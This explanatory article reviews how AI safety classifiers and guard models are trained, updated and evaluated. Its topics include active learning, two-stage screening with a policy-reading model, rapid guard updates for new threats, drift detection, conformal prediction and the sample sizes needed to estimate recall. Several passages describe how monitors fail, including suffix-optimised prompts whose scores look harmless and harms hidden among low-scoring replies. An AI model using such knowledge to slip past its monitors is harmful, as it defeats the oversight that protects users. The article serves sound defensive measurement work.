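Adversarial training raised average AUPRC by about 15 points with public data alone. The gain fell to 7.5 points with the synthetic data and 1.5 points with the labelled traffic. For self-harm, AUPRC rose from 0.063 to 0.281 with public data, but only from 0.621 to 0.632 with labelled traffic. For hate, adversarial training lowered AUPRC from 0.551 to 0.476 once the synthetic data were in the training set.

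The synthetic data and the adversarial training seem to have had overlapping effects. With adversarial training, adding the 69,000 synthetic examples changed the average by only 0.1 points. The improvement on public data is consistent with the theory of invariant features, which predicts that failure is certain only when the features match perfectly and the base rates differ.

### Choosing which texts to label

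OpenAI used the current classifier's scores to choose texts for labelling, a method called active learning. It selected texts with high or uncertain scores, along with some drawn at random.

To measure the benefit of active learning, the researchers started with a classifier trained on 6,000 public examples. In each of three rounds, they scored 500,000 texts from the traffic, had people label about 2,000, and retrained the classifier. About 40% of the texts chosen by active learning were undesired, compared with 3.4% of those chosen at random. A batch of 2,000 would contain about 37 self-harm texts instead of two, and about 13 hateful threats instead of fewer than one, a 22-fold increase that was the largest of any category. After three rounds, the classifier trained with active learning was better in every category than the one trained on randomly chosen texts.

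A poor classifier trained on proxy data can therefore still help find texts to label. But 40% of the texts found this way are undesired, so a developer who trains a new classifier on them has to correct its scores for the rate of undesired texts in actual traffic.

### A model that reads the policy

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two models that read a written policy and a piece of text, then reason about whether the text breaks the policy. They can judge users' messages, AI replies or whole conversations. When the policy changes, a developer only has to edit the instructions, so this kind of concept shift requires no new training data.

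OpenAI uses a similar internal model, Safety Reasoner, but running it on everything would take a lot of computing power. In some product launches, safety reasoning used up to 16% of total computing power. For biology and self-harm, small classifiers therefore pick out the relevant content first, and Safety Reasoner reviews what they find.

Using two stages can make precision acceptable at a low base rate. Suppose each stage has 95% recall and a 2% false positive rate, their errors are independent, and 1,000 of a million texts are unsafe. The first stage passes on 950 unsafe texts and about 20,000 safe ones, so its precision is under 5%. The second flags about 900 of the unsafe texts and 400 of the safe ones, a precision of nearly 70%. The second stage does not receive the 50 unsafe texts that the first missed, so the small classifier used in the first stage still needs training data that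 cover every kind of harm.

Labelled examples remain useful for difficult policies. OpenAI reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled texts can still do better than gpt-oss-safeguard.

The accompanying technical report, OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), gives scores on fixed test sets but no recall or precision figures for live traffic. Both models had an F1 of 0.83 on OpenAI's public moderation dataset, which contains web texts and machine-written examples, and about 0.80 on the user prompts in ToxicChat. In an internal test that applied several policies at once, the larger model matched the correct labels on every policy for 46% of texts, compared with 52% for Safety Reasoner.

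### Thirty examples of each new threat

A deployed guard also encounters kinds of harm that did not exist when its developers trained it. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the security company Sangfor updates its guard model for such cases. The model has 1.7 billion parameters and classifies either a user's request alone or a request with its reply. The paper does not report separate results for the two.

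1. Security staff confirm that the guard has a gap, describe it and collect at least 30 examples. This takes them about two hours.
2. Several language models write about 4,000 new texts, half harmful and half harmless. If the gap is a new disguise, they apply it to requests whose labels are already known. If it is a new kind of harm, they write harmful and harmless texts on the same subject.
3. Another program checks the labels against the boundary that the staff described.
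4. The current guard judges every text eight times. The system keeps all the texts that the guard got wrong or was unsure about, plus some of the easy ones.
5. It trains a new guard on these and all earlier data. The new version goes into use if its F1 is at least 0.95 on the new threat and has fallen by no more than 5 points on any older one.

The fourth step matters because a guard's mistakes on a new threat tend to be mostly misses or mostly false alarms. The original guard caught only 43% of texts that promoted or assisted gambling, but it flagged 67% of harmless role-play prompts. Keeping only the difficult texts would therefore train the new guard mostly on one class. Doing so lowered F1 by about 9 points for both gambling and role-play, compared with the chosen mixture.

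The whole update takes 16 to 24 hours, while the earlier manual process took 40 to 90. Between April and June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. Staff took over after it failed twice on attacks in a language with little training data. The language models wrote poor examples in that language.

F1 rose from 0.52 to 0.99 on the gambling texts and from 0.22 to 0.99 on false claims about which country a territory belongs to. Scores on six general safety benchmarks hardly changed over the six updates described in detail, so training on the new threats did not make the guard noticeably worse at detecting the old ones.

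These results are harder to apply to live traffic because the test sets are not random samples. Ming and colleagues describe them as harmful texts that the guard had let through and harmless ones that it had wrongly flagged, plus some harmless texts added by staff. This description must be incomplete, because the original guard caught 97% of the harmful role-play prompts. The updated guard had 98.9% recall and a 1.5% false positive rate on the gambling texts, nearly half of which were harmful. If the same rates held where one text in a thousand was harmful, only about 6% of its flags would be correct. The false positive rate on ordinary traffic may well be lower, since many of the harmless test texts were chosen for being difficult, but the paper doesn't report it.

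Three further test sets, reproduced from published attacks, contain only harmful texts, so a guard that flagged everything would have an F1 of 1.00. The final guard's F1 on these sets was between 0.92 and 0.97, which corresponds to a recall of 86–94%. The original guard's F1 was only 0.71 to 0.82, so the updates did help against attacks from outside Sangfor's traffic.

### What developers' reports leave out

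None of these reports gives the share of unsafe texts in live traffic that the system misses. Sangfor's figure of 14 out of 15 covers only threats that its staff or customers had noticed. Anthropic measured the false positive rate of Constitutional Classifiers on real conversations, but measured recall on attacks made for the test. Google tested Gemini's probes on selected sets of prompts.

Without recall measured on live traffic, a reader cannot tell whether a monitor catches most unsafe replies or only the familiar kinds. The OpenAI and Sangfor papers also omit false positive rates on ordinary traffic, so readers can't work out how many correct flags to expect.

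Outsiders also can't rerun the most relevant tests. Markov and colleagues could not publish their production test set, for privacy and legal reasons. Sangfor has released its test sets, so others can compare guards on the same texts, but results on selected texts don't show the error rates in use. A developer who adopts someone else's monitor has to measure those rates in their own system.

### Looking for changed texts

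A developer can check whether recent replies differ from the training texts without any safety labels, by training a second classifier to tell the two apart and testing it on examples it has not seen. An AUC near 0.5 means the classifier found no difference. If the AUC is high, the developer can read the replies it most confidently identified as recent to see whether the difference is a new subject or just a new layout.

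Testing on unseen examples is essential. Leong (2026, *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*) randomly split one collection of harmless prompts into groups of 300 and 200, then trained a classifier to tell the groups apart from 768 numbers describing each prompt. The classifier was right on 94% of the training examples, although there was no real difference between the groups. On unseen examples, its AUC was 0.53, close to the 0.5 expected from chance.

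Sangfor's system looks for unfamiliar conversations by measuring how far each one is from the ten most similar training texts. It groups the most distant conversations by subject, and staff look at a group once it has at least 30 members. This can reveal a new subject, but if a harm occurs once in a million conversations, it would take about 30 million conversations to form such a group.

Neither method detects a change in the correct labels, because replies look the same whichever rules apply. The developer can detect such changes by keeping a fixed set of old replies and having people relabel them under the current rules. Where the new labels differ from the stored ones, either the relevant rule has changed or the raters now apply it differently.

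### Watching the scores

A developer can also watch the monitor's own scores. Leong tested this only on prompts, using four safety classifiers and several kinds of change. Each test began with 500 harmless prompts and then switched abruptly to 300 others, mostly harmful.

The detector compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with a reference set from the start of the stream. For every possible score, it calculates the share of recent texts and the share of reference texts that score at or below it. The largest gap between these shares is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. If 95% of the reference scores but only 60% of the recent ones are below 0.2, the statistic is at least 0.35. The detector raises an alarm when the statistic exceeds a threshold set on streams without a change.

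In 86.8% of 800 tests, the monitor raised an alarm only after the change and raised no alarm in a matching stream without a change. Every other test failed because of a false alarm, either before the change or in the unchanged stream. Depending on the classifier, 2.0–9.5% of the unchanged streams had a false alarm. With a window of 100 scores, the average delay was about 40 prompts. The table shows the average delay over both window sizes for four of the changes.

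| Classifier | Paraphrased harmful prompts | Harmful prompts in Singlish | Public jailbreaks | Prompts with suffixes optimised to fool a classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 28.4 | 32.2 | 23.5 | 36.5 |
| Text-Moderation | 34.6 | 33.2 | 24.8 | 25.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 69.6 | 93.9 | 42.4 | 27.9 |
| ShieldGemma | 85.6 | 83.3 | 27.6 | 27.7 |

These delays do not measure how quickly the detector responds to a drop in a classifier's accuracy. The new prompts were mostly harmful, so a classifier that correctly gave them high scores would also set off the alarm. When Leong used 22 prompts whose suffixes had fooled DeBERTa, monitoring DeBERTa's scores missed the change in 38 of 40 tests, because the attacks had given most of the prompts scores like those of harmless ones.

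The switch was also complete, whereas a new attack on a live system usually makes up a small share of the traffic. In a simulation with a constant share of new prompts, the detector caught the change in at least 80% of streams only when that share was at least 20%. Methods that add up small deviations over time did so with a share of only 4%, after about 930 prompts. A rise in unsafe texts from one to two in a thousand is far smaller than either of these shares.

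Ordinary variety in the texts can also cause alarms. When Leong replaced the uniform harmless prompts with a mixture that included conversations, code and creative writing, the false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Setting the threshold on a sample of the mixture reduced the rate to 2.6%. A developer should therefore set the alarm threshold using the system's own traffic, and treat an alarm as a reason to label some recent texts.

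### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a classifier's scores into sets of possible labels, with a guarantee about how often the sets contain the right one. To get a 90% guarantee, the developer takes 99 texts with known labels and calculates one minus the probability the classifier gave each correct label. The 90th smallest of these numbers becomes the limit for including a label in a set.

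Suppose the limit is 0.35. A label then goes into a new text's set if the classifier gives that label a probability of at least 0.65. A text with a 0.8 probability of being unsafe gets the set {unsafe}. At 0.5, neither label qualifies, so the system sends the text to a person. With a limit above 0.5, uncertain texts would get both labels and also go to a person.

The guarantee assumes that the new text and the 99 old ones are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. The new text's number is then equally likely to have any rank among the 100 (ignoring ties), so it is within the limit at least 90% of the time. The guarantee holds even if the classifier is poor, though more texts then get an empty set or both labels. It no longer applies if the new texts come from a different medium or follow a different policy.

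In Leong's tests, the share of prediction sets containing the correct label fell from 91% to 39.5% for DeBERTa and from 89% to 17.5% for Llama Guard when the prompts changed to paraphrased harmful ones. The calibration prompts were all harmless and the new ones were all labelled harmful, so the assumption would have failed even if the writing style had stayed the same.

In theory, a developer can restore the guarantee under covariate shift by giving the calibration texts accurate importance weights. Leong estimated these weights with a classifier trained to separate old texts from new ones. For three of the four safety classifiers, the separation was perfect, so every calibration text got the minimum weight and the weighting had almost no effect. Reducing each text's description to 32 numbers before estimating the weights raised the share of correct sets on public jailbreaks from 55.5% to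 88.5% for Llama Guard, and from 69% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. These results cover only one kind of change, and they carry no guarantee because the method limits the weights and departs from the theory in other ways.

Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee is weak for rare harms. It applies only on average over all texts, so if one text in a thousand is unsafe, the sets could omit the correct label for every unsafe text and still contain it for 99.9% of all texts. Calibrating on unsafe texts alone would give a guarantee for that class, but the developer would need a sample of unsafe texts from the target medium.

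### How many texts a recall estimate needs

Suppose a developer has 300 randomly chosen unsafe texts from the target medium and the monitor flags all of them. If its true miss rate were *m*, the probability of no misses would be (1 − *m*)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when *m* is about 1%, so the developer can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 1%. In general, no misses in *n* texts gives a 95% upper limit of about 3/*n* on the miss rate. With five misses in 300, the upper limit would be about 3.5%.

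The same arithmetic applies to false alarms. One of Leong's other detectors had none in 40 streams, but its true false-alarm rate could still be about 7% by this calculation, or 8.8% by the slightly stricter one in the paper.

If one text in a thousand is unsafe, a random sample needs about 300,000 texts to include 300 unsafe ones on average, and about 330,000 for a 95% chance of including at least 300. At 30 seconds per text, labelling 300,000 texts would take one person 2,500 hours.

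Small labelling errors can also ruin such a sample. If the raters wrongly mark one safe text in a thousand as unsafe, they add about 300 false cases to the 300 real ones. A perfect monitor would flag none of the false cases, so its measured recall would be about 50%.

Precision is much easier to measure than recall, because the developer only has to label a sample of the flagged replies. About 400 are enough to estimate it to within five percentage points. However, that sample can't be used to estimate recall. Suppose a monitor flags 2,000 of a million replies and half the flags are correct. Its recall is 91% if it missed 100 unsafe replies, but only 10% if it missed 9,000. The flagged replies are the same in both cases, so the developer also has to label some replies that the monitor did not flag.

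OpenAI's checks on its annotators have a related limit. For each category, auditors reviewed ten texts that annotators had marked as undesired and ten that the classifier gave a more than 50% probability of being undesired. This is a sensible way to find labelling mistakes on rare texts, but it would miss an unsafe text that the annotator marked as harmless and the classifier scored below 50%.

### Sampling by score

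The developer can reduce the labelling work by sampling high-scoring texts at a higher rate, as in active learning, and then weighting each text to correct for this. A text with a one in ten chance of selection counts as ten texts. The estimates are right on average as long as the developer knows these chances and every text has some chance of selection.

The table gives an invented example for the million replies.

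| Group | Replies | Labelled | Unsafe among those labelled | Each counts as | Estimated unsafe replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,000 | 500 | 250 | 4 | 1,000 |
| Just below the threshold | 20,000 | 2,000 | 20 | 10 | 200 |
| Low scores | 978,000 | 4,890 | 0 | 200 | 0 |

The 7,390 labels give an estimated recall of 1,000/1,200, or 83%. A simple random sample of the same size would probably contain only about nine unsafe replies.

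Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the low-scoring replies. Even if a sample of 4,890 contains no unsafe replies, there could still be about 600 in the whole group, which would lower recall to 56%. If the borrowed training data lacked a whole kind of harm, such as polite encouragement of a delusion, the missed replies would probably be in this group. The developer can sample parts of the group more heavily, such as replies that a different classifier flags or that users have reported, and apply the same correction. The sample must still include randomly chosen replies from the rest of the group, because these other signals can miss the same unsafe replies as the monitor.

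The correction also magnifies labelling mistakes. If a rater wrongly marks one low-scoring reply as unsafe, that reply counts as 200 and the estimated recall falls from 83% to 71%. A second person should therefore check every "unsafe" label among the low-scoring replies, and a sample of the "safe" ones.
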